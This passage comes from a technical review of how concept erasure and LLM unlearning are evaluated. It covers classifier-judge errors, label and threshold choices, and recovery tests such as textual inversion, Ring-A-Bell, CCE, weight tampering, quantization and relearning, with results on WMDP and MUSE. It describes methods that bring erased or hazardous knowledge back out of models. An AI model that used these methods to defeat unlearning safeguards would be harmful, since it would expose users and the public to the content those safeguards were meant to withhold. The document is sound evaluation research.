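The ratio in the last column is an upper limit on NudeNet's sensitivity, the share of images containing the target that a judge flags, because false alarms can only raise NudeNet's rate. If the human labels are correct, NudeNet catches at most three quarters of the nudity in the original generator's images and at most about a fifth to a third of it after erasure. A reader who relied on NudeNet would think ESD had reduced nudity to 5% of images, but people still saw it in 24%.

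The comparison isn't exact, because people rated images for 100 prompts and the classifiers scored images for 200. But a difference in prompts should affect the edited and unedited generators similarly, so it can't easily explain such a large drop in the ratio. The ratio may also drop because erasure leaves more borderline pictures, which people count as nudity and NudeNet does not. The classifiers were more reliable for ranking. NudeNet put the five methods in the same order as the human raters, and Open-NSFW2 differed only on ESD and ACE, which are nearly tied.

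Xiang and colleagues report false positives from NudeNet. They tested their edited generator with several attacks, which search for ways to make it produce the erased concept again. At a confidence threshold of 0.45, NudeNet found nudity in 30.5% of cases (36 of 118) under one attack and 19.5% under another. A stricter rule that they devised found none under either attack.

Under that rule, LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for moderating images, answers two questions about an image. The first is whether sexual anatomy is recognizable, and the second is about the composition as a whole. The image counts only if LlavaGuard clearly favors yes on both questions and either its yes on anatomy is very strong or NudeNet's confidence is at least 0.70.

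Xiang and colleagues set the cut-offs using 83 labelled images. The rule raised no false alarms on the 64 images without recognizable nudity but missed 4 of the 19 with it, a sensitivity of 79% (95% interval about 57% to 91%). It would probably do worse on new images, because the cut-offs were chosen using these same 83 labels. At 79% sensitivity, finding no recognizable nudity in 118 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

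The rule also favors the method it evaluates. Xiang and colleagues' generator sometimes covers anatomy with a blur or a texture like a censor's mosaic, and the rule counts both as success. Under the attack with the 30.5% rate, their method ranks fourth of nine by NudeNet but ties for first by the rule. Their main result is less sensitive to the choice of classifier or rule, since their method has the lowest rate by both under TINA+, an attack that uses no text.

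### How a judge's errors can reverse a ranking

The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. Let p be the true share of images that contain the target. Sensitivity applies to those images, so the judge correctly flags a share of sensitivity × p. The other images make up 1 − p of the total. Specificity is the share of them that the judge correctly passes, so it wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Adding the two gives the rate that a benchmark reports:

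observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Take two invented methods and a judge that catches 80% of real cases from both. Method A's images contain many blurred or skin-coloured shapes that set off false alarms, so specificity is 0.90 on A and 0.98 on B. Out of 1,000 images from each:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that contain the target | 40 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 32 | 64 |
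| Wrongly flagged | 96 | 18 |
| True rate | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Observed rate | 12.8% | 8.2% |

A is twice as good as B but appears about 50% worse, because three quarters of the images counted against A are false alarms.

This can't happen if the judge is equally accurate on both methods. Rearranging the formula gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

If a classifier does better than chance and its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every erasure method, the rate at which it detects the target rises with the true rate. The ranking of methods is then correct, apart from sampling noise, but the differences between them appear smaller than they are. At a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, a true difference of 4 percentage points appears as 2.8, and a method that erased the target perfectly would still have a detection rate of 10%.

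As erasure methods improve, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged images because fewer images contain the target. When the target appears in 1% of images, a classifier with the same 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 2.8% of all images, and about 70% of those flagged are false alarms.

The formula can also show that two classifiers' results differ too much for error alone to be a likely explanation. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, NudeNet flagged 94.1% of the images that the unedited generator produced from ordinary prompts for nudity, while their rule flagged 35.6%. If the rule has a sensitivity of 79% and no false positives, the true rate is about 45%, and NudeNet would have to flag at least 89% of the images without recognizable nudity. More likely, NudeNet and the rule are counting different things.

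### Which labels count as nudity

NudeNet's labels cover much more than sexual anatomy, so researchers have to decide which ones to count. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) publish enough detail in *ScaleErasure* to show how much the results depend on that choice. They adapted several erasure methods to Infinity-2B, an image generator that starts with a very coarse picture and refines it. They then generated images for the 931 I2P prompts labelled as sexual and counted NudeNet's detections under nine labels.

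NudeNet made 1,042 detections in the original generator's images. Of these, 485 were armpits, 195 were bellies and 31 were feet, which together make up 68% of the "nudity" total. The next table separates these three from the rest, and its last column covers buttocks, female breasts, female and male genitals, and the anus. SLD steers a generator away from unsafe content during image generation, without changing its weights.

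| Generator | All nine labels | Armpits, belly, feet | Male chest | Other five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-2B, unedited | 1,042 | 711 | 28 | 303 |
| SLD, medium strength | 744 | 519 | 24 | 201 |
| UCE | 646 | 288 | 13 | 345 |
| RECE | 549 | 255 | 16 | 278 |
| ESD, version u | 296 | 205 | 9 | 82 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | 135 | 1 | 46 |

UCE reduced total nudity detections by 38%, but almost all of the reduction came from armpits and bellies. Detections under the last five labels, which most people would call nudity, rose by 14% overall, and detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303. UCE and RECE both do better than SLD on the total but worse on those five labels. ScaleErasure ranks first on both measures, so the choice of labels does not affect Wang and colleagues' claim for their own method.

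These are counts of detections, and one image can contribute several. The results for UCE come from a version adapted to a different kind of generator, so they provide little evidence about UCE on Stable Diffusion. Even with these limits, when a paper reports only the total, readers can mistake that total for a measure of explicit content.

Which set of labels is appropriate depends on what a service bans. If it bans swimwear, a test that doesn't count bare bellies would underrepresent the construct. If it bans only explicit images, counting them adds irrelevant variance. Xiang and colleagues exclude underwear, swimwear and men's chests, so their "nudity" is a narrower construct than Wang and colleagues'.

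Researchers also choose how confident NudeNet must be before a detection counts. Xiang and colleagues used 0.45 when they reported NudeNet alone, and Wang and colleagues used 0.6. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) chose 0.8, above the default, because they found too many false alarms at lower settings. A higher threshold improves specificity but lowers sensitivity.

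In the noise experiment, the average confidence under light noise was 0.68. An image with that score would count as nudity at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. With somewhat more noise, the average was 0.51, which would count at 0.45 but not at 0.6 or 0.8. Two papers that report a "NudeNet rate" at different thresholds can therefore classify the same image differently.

### When the judge also guides the erasure

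Some methods use a classifier during erasure and again to judge the resulting images. If the same classifier does both jobs, training may favour images in which it fails to recognize the concept, even if the concept is still visible. The classifier's score will then improve faster than the erasure itself.

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested for this directly. A generator starts each picture from random noise, and an erased target can reappear from some noise patterns but not others. Their technique, adaptive noise sampling, concentrates training on the patterns that bring the target back. At each step it generates 20 candidate images, scores them with NudeNet and trains on the four with the highest scores. To avoid circularity, they used Open-NSFW2 as the judge for the main results. They also repeated the evaluation with NudeNet as both guide and judge, and collected the human labels described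 above.

The next table shows how much the number of failures fell when they added the technique to each of four existing methods:

| Method | NudeNet, the guide | Open-NSFW2, a separate judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 56% | 61% | 89% |
| ACE | 92% | 88% | 95% |
| EAP | 30% | 44% | 50% |
| Receler | 59% | 53% | 34% |

NudeNet, the classifier used as the guide, gives the largest measured improvement only for Receler, where the fall is 59% by NudeNet, 53% by the separate classifier and 34% by the human raters. For the other three methods, the human raters saw a larger improvement than NudeNet measured. If circularity inflated scores in general, the NudeNet improvement would be the largest for all four methods.

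The Receler result still affects its comparison with EAP. With the technique added, NudeNet flags 102 of Receler's 4,000 images and 276 of EAP's, which makes Receler look far better. But people found nudity in more of Receler's images, 435 of 2,000 compared with 372 for EAP. A separate automatic classifier, Open-NSFW2, would not have prevented this mistake, since it flags 326 images for Receler and 638 for EAP.

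The circularity may be modest partly because NudeNet only selects the training images. Training does not follow NudeNet's gradient, so the model being trained cannot directly learn which small changes would fool the classifier. Methods that directly optimize a classifier's score would be more prone to circularity. The choice of the model used to select images also mattered fairly little here. When Komaei Koma and colleagues replaced NudeNet with CLIP, failures as judged by Open-NSFW2 rose from 201 to 210 for ESD and from 60 to 78 for ACE, compared with about 500 for each without the technique.

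Circularity can also arise when the same classifier is used to prepare the data and judge the results. For the Taylor Swift experiment, Xiang and colleagues used GCD to find her face in the source pictures, to confirm that the edited faces no longer matched her, and to score the finished generator. If GCD ignores a feature people use to recognize her, that feature could survive all three steps. Similarly, Kil and colleagues picked the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 toxicity in each I2P category, and also reported Q16 as one of their judges.

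### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model can follow written criteria, which makes it more flexible than a detector with fixed labels. HUB uses one to judge styles and characters. Kil and colleagues scored the same images with several judges. Their main judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, which sorts each image into one of four classes. For nudity, the classes are "not relevant" (no person in the image), "safe" (a fully covered person), "partial" and "full". Their safety rate is the share of images rated "safe" or "partial".

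The next table shows results for 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that generates prompts to elicit erased content. SAFREE and SGF, used together here, are add-ons that steer the generator as it produces an image. EBSG, Kil and colleagues' method, steers only the affected part of the image. All figures are percentages of images.

| Method | Flagged by NudeNet at 0.8 | Rated full | Rated not relevant | Safety rate |
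|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited generator | 63.3 | 50.6 | 3.8 | 45.6 |
| RECE | 8.9 | 0.0 | 45.6 | 54.4 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 84.8 |
| EBSG | 11.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 96.2 |

SAFREE with SGF is best by NudeNet, RECE by the rate of full nudity, and EBSG by the safety rate. On MMA-Diffusion, a larger set of 1,000 prompts, NudeNet flagged 42.5% of the images from EBSG and 12.5% of those from SAFREE with SGF. On the same images, the order was reversed when the vision-language model rated full nudity, at 15.4% for EBSG and 18.6% for SAFREE with SGF.

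Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of success. Kil and colleagues object that detectors reward a generator for collapsing into noise, since noise contains no nudity. Their safety rate therefore gives no credit for a picture without a person. RECE drew no full nudity but scored 54.4%, because nearly half of its pictures lost the person. If the construct is erasure, that loss is irrelevant variance and belongs in a separate score for what the generator keeps. The safety rate also gives full credit for partial nudity, which under the written criteria includes a topless person wearing bottoms, whereas Xiang and colleagues' rule would count visible female breasts as a failure.

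The same method can rank best or worst depending on the definition. On I2P's self-harm prompts, Q16 flagged 13.3% of images from SLD at its maximum strength, the lowest share of any method, but the safety rate for the same images was also the lowest, at 5.0%. Most of these images had probably lost the subject of the prompt altogether.

EBSG leads on the measure that its own authors designed, so independent evidence for that measure is important. Kil and colleagues asked 20 people to classify 400 images across eight kinds of content, and compared the model's label with the majority label for the 328 images that received at least three votes. The labels matched for 62.2% of these images, or 82.6% if safe and partial count as the same answer. With those two classes merged, agreement was 93.0% for sexual content but 78.6% for hate and 70.0% for harassment, where the decision depends on what people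 seem to be doing to each other.

Agreement alone doesn't show whether the judge model flags too many images or too few. People rated 34 of the 328 images as full violations, while the model rated 85 that way. It caught 32 of the 34, a sensitivity of 94%, but it also flagged 53 of the other 294, so its specificity was 82%. At that specificity, a method that prevented every full violation would still appear to fail on 18% of images. These figures pool all eight kinds of content, and the model is probably more accurate on nudity alone. They also pool images from the unedited generator, SAFREE and EBSG. Without separate figures for each method, readers can't tell whether the model's errors favour EBSG.

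In a second test, the model had to pick the safer image in each of 672 pairs or declare a tie. It was right in 94.7% of the pairs where it picked one, but in only 41.8% of all pairs, because it declared a tie in more than half. GPT-4o was right every time it picked one, but it did so even less often. These models recognize clear differences well, but erased images often differ only slightly from one another.

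### How much to trust human ratings

Human raters are the closest thing to a reference standard for what a picture shows, but their answers depend on the question. Komaei Koma and colleagues asked only whether nudity was present, so each rater had to decide whether a partly covered body counted. They report no figure for agreement between the raters. Kil and colleagues gave their raters written definitions, but a majority label still does not show whether the vote was unanimous or close.

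Small rating studies can also mix different kinds of erased content in one score. Wang and colleagues had ten people rate 20 groups of images from 1 to 5 for how well each method had erased the target. SLD at medium strength averaged 3.7 and UCE averaged 3.2, although SLD ranks behind UCE on NudeNet's total. The raters' order matches the narrower count of five labels. But the 20 groups also included violence, copyrighted characters and artistic styles, so the ratings can't show which count is right for nudity.

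People can't label every image in every benchmark, but they can measure a judge's errors, and researchers can then correct the observed rate by solving the formula for p:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For method A in the invented example, the correction gives (0.128 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, which is the true rate of 4%. It works only with error rates measured on the method's own images, because a classifier's accuracy on the unedited generator can be a poor guide to its accuracy after erasure. Estimating a specificity of 0.90 to within 3 points takes about 400 labelled images without the target. Sensitivity is harder to estimate, since a good method leaves few images that contain the target. At a true rate of 4%, raters would have to check about 2,500 random images to find 100 with the target, and those would fix a sensitivity of 0.8 only to within about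 8 points. The five students in Komaei Koma and colleagues' study labelled 20,000 images in all, so checks of this size are practical.

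## Recovery tests compared with benchmark rankings

A standard score uses outputs from ordinary prompts, so even a perfect judge can assess only those outputs. In a recovery test, evaluators try to bring the target back by changing the inputs, training the model further or altering its weights. If the standard score measures removal, the methods that score highest should still rank highest after a recovery test.

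Critics often sum up recovery results by saying that unlearning doesn't last, which can refer to several separate findings. A method may leave more of the target behind than its benchmark score suggests. Methods may also rank differently under recovery tests, so that a developer who picked the top-scoring method picked the wrong one. Recovery tests may disagree with each other about the ranking, in which case no single test can supply the right order. These findings don't always occur together. For example, a benchmark can overstate every method's success and still rank the methods correctly.

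### Seven image methods

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used classifiers to check generated images for the target. Two of their recovery tests, textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, search for inputs that bring the target back. Both need the edited model's weights, and textual inversion is not limited to real words. A third test does not search for inputs but needs control over the random noise in image generation. All figures are percentages of images, and the last column shows how often the edited model still generates other concepts correctly.

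| Method | Standard score | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Noise test | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| ESD, version u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD, version x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
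| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

The standard score greatly overstated erasure for some of the seven methods, but not for gradient ascent. Standard scores ranged from 0.0% to 4.4%, which could suggest that all seven methods were almost completely successful, but after textual inversion the range was 0.6% to 71.2%.

The order changed much less. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well an order survives. It ranks the n methods on each test, takes the difference d between each method's two ranks, and combines the differences:

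ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When the seven methods are ranked by the textual inversion test instead of the standard score, STEREO drops from first to third, task vectors rise from fourth to second, four methods move by one place, and UCE stays last. The squared differences in rank add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72 ÷ 336 = 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.75 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 0.61 for the noise test.

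However, these correlations are imprecise because they are based on only seven methods. Two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.79 about 2% of the time, at least 0.75 about 3% of the time, and at least 0.61 about 8% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.79 runs from near zero to 0.97.

A high rank correlation can also hide changes that matter to a developer. ESD's version u beats task vectors by 1.2 points on the standard score but loses to them by 25.6 points after textual inversion. The rank correlation reflects only the change in order between these two methods, not the size of the gap.

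The result also depends on how the images are scored. Lu and colleagues report CLIP scores for the same images, measured against the target's name. When the methods are ranked by CLIP score, their order before the recovery test has almost no relation to their order after it (the correlation is −0.14 for textual inversion and −0.21 for UnlearnDiffAtk). Gradient ascent moves from last place to first in both tests. Its images had the highest CLIP score under ordinary prompts even though the classifiers found the target in only 0.6% of them, so differences in CLIP score before the recovery test probably reflect something other than the target.

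The classifier rankings may also agree because some methods damage the generator as a whole. STEREO, gradient ascent and task vectors do the most damage to unrelated concepts, and they are also the three methods most resistant to textual inversion. Ranking the methods by this damage matches the textual inversion results (0.93) better than ranking them by the standard score does. A generator that has become worse at drawing everything will show less of the target on any test, so the rankings could agree even if the standard score measured removal poorly.

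The noise test found some targets that the searches had missed. In one example, it recovered a church from edited generators after textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed.

The noise test also raises a doubt about the standard scores, which come from a setting that adds no noise during image generation. Under a common setting that does, classifiers found the target in 13.0% of images from ESD's version u, 20.4% from version x and 16.9% from UCE. These figures may be too high if Lu and colleagues kept the most target-like of several attempts, as they did in the noise test. But many users choose the noise-adding setting without intending to recover erased concepts.

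### Methods that tie near zero

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the small differences between standard scores still gave some information about the order. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where such differences gave no information about it. The paper compares seven methods for erasing nudity, including its own, also called BARRIER. CCE is a recovery test based on textual inversion, and Ring-A-Bell, like UnlearnDiffAtk, searches for text prompts. The figures are percentages of images with nudity.

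| Method | Standard score | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited generator | 74.73 | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 |
| ESD | 3.15 | 43.15 | 35.79 | 86.31 |
| BARRIER | 3.15 | 37.89 | 16.84 | 13.68 |
| RECE | 4.21 | 53.08 | 9.47 | 46.31 |
| MACE | 6.31 | 41.93 | 5.26 | 66.31 |
| UCE | 20.00 | 70.52 | 35.78 | 70.52 |

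AdvUnlearn and STEREO tie for first place on the standard score, but under CCE, nudity appears about 16 times as often with AdvUnlearn as with STEREO.

Ties like this are typical of a floor effect, in which scores cluster at the bottom of a scale and hide real differences. In unlearning, developers aim for the lowest scores, so floor effects become more common as methods improve.

The samples appear too small to distinguish methods with similarly low rates. Nearly all the rates in the table are multiples of 1/95, which suggests that each comes from 95 images and that 1.05% is a single image. One image out of 95 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 6%. A researcher would need about 2,300 images per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 1% and 2%.

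But a larger sample would probably not have revealed AdvUnlearn's weakness. AdvUnlearn was trained against an automated search for text prompts, and it resists both prompt-based tests slightly better than STEREO does. CCE uses inputs that no ordinary text can produce. Even a very precise estimate of the rate under ordinary prompts would not measure how the model responds to such inputs, so the problem is construct underrepresentation as well as the floor effect.

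Across the seven methods, the standard score's rank correlation is 0.85 with UnlearnDiffAtk, 0.60 with Ring-A-Bell and 0.43 with CCE. Whether the methods keep the same order therefore depends on the recovery test, even when the methods and target are the same.

CCE and Lu and colleagues' textual inversion gave fairly similar results on three methods that both papers tested: 70.5% and 71.2% for UCE, 46.3% and 58.2% for RECE, and 4.2% and 6.3% for STEREO. Because the papers used different targets and judges, this agreement is convergent evidence, in Campbell and Fiske's sense, that the tests measure something about the methods.

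Recovery tests can have the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. In one of Weng and colleagues' tests, which requires the edited model's weights, the erased object came back in 92.9% of images for ESD, 94.4% for Receler and 94.9% for UCE. All three methods failed, and their scores are too close to rank them. Similarly, *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) finds that image-unlearning methods look about equally vulnerable to further training when the evaluator uses Adam, a common training algorithm. The paper reports that its own method, which is meant to delay relearning, is also less effective under Adam.

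### Chance scores on WMDP

Random guessing on WMDP gives an expected accuracy of 25%. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known early demonstration that a model can score near this level and still have knowledge that can be recovered. The paper tests RMU, NPO and refusal training on Zephyr-7B, a small language model that originally answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy afterwards and describes each recovery test by what it requires.

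| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the model's internal activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Searching for text to add to the question, with access to the weights | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Changing activations while the model runs | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Removing a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
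| Slight further training on the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Slight further training on the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

A small amount of further training on the retain set restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. The retain set contains general biology and excludes the hazardous material, so the model is unlikely to have learned thousands of specialist facts from so little of it. Training on the forget set raised accuracy to 62.4%, only slightly higher than training on the retain set did, and relearning is a more plausible explanation in that case. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) mistakenly attributes the 62.4% to the retain set, though its main objection is that recovery tests may themselves give the model information.

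These results clearly show that the standard benchmark overstates unlearning. They are weaker evidence that recovery tests change the ranking, because the three standard scores are within 2 points of each other, and with 1,273 questions a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The recovery tests separate the methods, but the rankings differ from test to test. RMU comes out worst on five of the six tests and best on the sixth, where the evaluator only reads the activations. An evaluator who relied on that test would have concluded that RMU removed the knowledge most thoroughly. The differences between the methods also disappeared with much more training on the retain set, after which all three models recovered fully.

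*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison of eight methods on Llama-3-8B. Five of its 11 recovery tests work through the input, and the other six are tampering tests, which need access to the model's activations or weights. For each method, the paper reports the highest accuracy that any test in each group achieved.

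They also combine forgetting and general ability in one figure:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

A method that reduced accuracy to chance without other damage would score 1. ELM, which trains the model to answer like a novice in the subject, scores (0.46 − 0.03) ÷ 0.45 = 0.95. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, scores (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45 = 0.09 because it left the model barely fluent.

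| Method | Standard score | Best input test | Best tampering test | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |

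ELM has the best standard score and the second-best unlearning score, yet after tampering it answers as many questions as the original model does under the same tests. The rank correlation between the standard score and the best tampering result is −0.59, so methods with better standard scores tended to recover more. Without GradDiff and TAR, whose models had difficulty producing fluent text, the correlation is still −0.53.

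Among methods that reach the floor, those with better WMDP scores showed no sign of greater resistance to tampering, which is a problem for the benchmark's validity. The results do not establish that good WMDP scores cause poor robustness. The eight scores lie between 24% and 32%, so part of their order is noise, and a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight.

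The two groups of recovery tests also rank the methods differently, with a rank correlation of −0.16 across the eight methods. RR is second best under input tests and sixth under tampering, and RMU is the reverse. Che and colleagues nonetheless find that success at tampering correlates with success through inputs across all 65 of their models, which include several stages of training for each method. Some of these models are weakly unlearned and others strongly, and a test can be good enough to separate those two groups without being able to rank the best version of each method.

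### Quantization and the MUSE scores

Most of these tests assume an evaluator who is deliberately trying to recover what was meant to be removed. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization, a routine step that stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, can undo unlearning by accident.

Quantization to N bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

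Δ = largest absolute weight ÷ 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, weights are rounded in steps of 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, and the change is lost. They round to about 3.1 and 4.7 at 8 bits, so most of the change remains. Developers usually keep the weight changes small to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding is more likely to cancel them.

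These are results on MUSE's news articles, before and after 4-bit quantization:

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | −99.8 → −99.8 |
| Retain model | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 0.0 → −2.2 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 87.1 → −99.1 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | −91.6 → −99.8 |
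| NPO with retain training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 107.2 → −99.8 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | −94.0 → −99.8 |

Quantization barely changes the scores of the retain model, which is the control, so it doesn't raise these scores in general. But it brings the four unlearned models close to the quantized original. Their knowledge scores span 19 points before quantization and less than 4 afterwards, so a developer who planned to quantize would gain very little from choosing the top-ranked one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that unlearning methods that protect other abilities leave an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits changes little.

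With retain training, the privacy scores of both methods change sign. NPO's score goes from 107.2, which indicates implausibly low probability, to −99.8, the same as for a model that has unlearned nothing. Judged only by distance from the ideal value of zero, this change would look like a slight improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rounding explanation by unlearning with larger weight changes, concentrated in the parts of the model most relevant to the target. For NPO with retain training on the Harry Potter books, verbatim memory then stayed at 0.0 after quantization, whereas it rose from 3.2 to 66.0 with the usual version, which supports the explanation. But the larger changes can also harm other abilities. With gradient ascent and retain training, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1% to 0.2%.

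Fan and colleagues saw the effect for NPO on the MUSE books but not on WMDP, where 4-bit quantization left NPO's accuracy unchanged and lowered RMU's by one point. On the books, quantization lowered RMU's score for the forgotten material from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also lowered the retain-set score from 59.6 to 25.8, so the model had become worse overall rather than better at unlearning.

### Different kinds of further training

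Further training is the recovery test that papers on text unlearning discuss most, but the material used for it can decide which method wins. Fan and colleagues compared NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B. They trained the unlearned models further, either on text from the forget set or on tasks unrelated to biology, and then measured accuracy on WMDP's questions again:

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
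| Standard score | 36% | 32% |
| Training on the forget set | 69% | 79% |
| Training on school mathematics | 60% | 32% |
| Training to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 70% | 35% |
| Training to classify the mood of film reviews | 53% | 36% |
| Quantization | 36% | 29% |

An evaluator who retrained the models only on the forget set would rank NPO 10 points ahead of RMU, while one who used only the unrelated tasks would rank RMU ahead by 17 to 35 points. Training the NPO model to compare sentences restored as many correct answers as training it on the hazardous biology text.

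Fan and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of disturbance. Training on the forget set pushes the model directly towards the missing material, as a targeted attack would. Unrelated training changes the weights for other reasons, and any recovery is a side effect. In their comparison of 12 methods, resistance to adversarial prompts correlated more closely with resistance to training on the forget set than with resistance to unrelated training. They suggest that adversarial prompts and forget-set text both act on the model through the forgotten topic.

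This explanation classifies the results but does not show what happens inside the models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still calls the mechanism behind relearning poorly understood.

Studies also use the word "unrelated" for very different training materials. Łucki and colleagues describe their retain set, which includes general biology, as unrelated to the hazardous questions, and training on it restored almost all of the accuracy lost to RMU. Training on Fan and colleagues' mathematics problems restored none. The base models differ, but so do the topics, since general biology is much closer to hazardous biology than school mathematics is. RMU disturbs a model's activations on particular topics, and perhaps only training on nearby topics repairs them. Testing this would require an experiment that varies only how close the training topic is to the unlearned one,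 because the two papers differ in too many other ways.

Image tests disagree in similar ways. Of the three methods Weng and colleagues tested, Receler does best on ordinary prompts, and also on adversarial prompts and learned inputs that replace words. But ESD does best when generation starts from data extracted from a picture of the object using the unedited generator. It scores 57.3%, compared with 79.0% for Receler and 95.2% for UCE (lower is better). That data already carries traces of the object, which also complicates Lu and colleagues' tests with partial pictures.

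### Scores for ordinary use

A defender of the standard score can accept all these results and reply that the score was never meant to predict them. In Messick's terms, "customers will rarely see the target" and "the target is gone" are different interpretations of the score.

If a company runs an image generator on its own servers, fixes all the settings and accepts only text, its customers can't train the model or give it inputs other than words. For this company, AdvUnlearn's drop in nudity from 74.7% to about 1% is a real benefit, and the 66.3% under CCE comes from an attack its customers cannot carry out. Łucki and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their tests assume more access than RMU's developers set out to defend against.

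Che and colleagues answer that evaluators could treat tampering as a safety margin against prompts that nobody has found yet, much as engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect. Their data partly support this, since the best tampering test recovered more than the best input test for all eight methods. But the gap can be large. Tampering raised RR to 66%, while the best input test reached only 28%. A poor result under tampering is therefore a warning, but it does not show that customers could get the same answers through prompts.

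The defence also requires a realistic account of ordinary use. People ordinarily reword questions, quantize models and change noise settings, and each of these can change the standard score substantially. Recovering an erased concept may not require access to the edited model's weights. Weng and colleagues learned inputs from the public, unedited generator and used them on the edited ones, which raised the reproduction rate from 26.5% to 41.2% for ESD and from 18.5% to 35.7% for UCE. A service that lets customers upload such inputs to personalize pictures would be vulnerable even if it kept its weights secret.

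When a developer publishes a model's weights, further training is ordinary use, because people often download models to adapt them to new tasks. A standard score is therefore weak evidence of how such a model will behave a month after release. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported safety testing before it publicly released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

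## Whether recovery tests are themselves valid

All of these results depend on the assumption that a recovery test brings out knowledge the model already had, which Feng and colleagues question. They argue that further training, or adding a carefully chosen string of text to each question, also gives the model new information, which an evaluator may mistake for something unlearning left behind. They also argue that the verdict can depend on how the evaluator marks the answers. If they are right, recovery scores contain construct-irrelevant variance, as standard scores do.

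### Can a recovery test teach the answers?

To test further training, Feng and colleagues made ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They trained the small language model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it could not have known the answers. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose substantially. In a recovery test, that rise would have looked like forgotten knowledge coming back.

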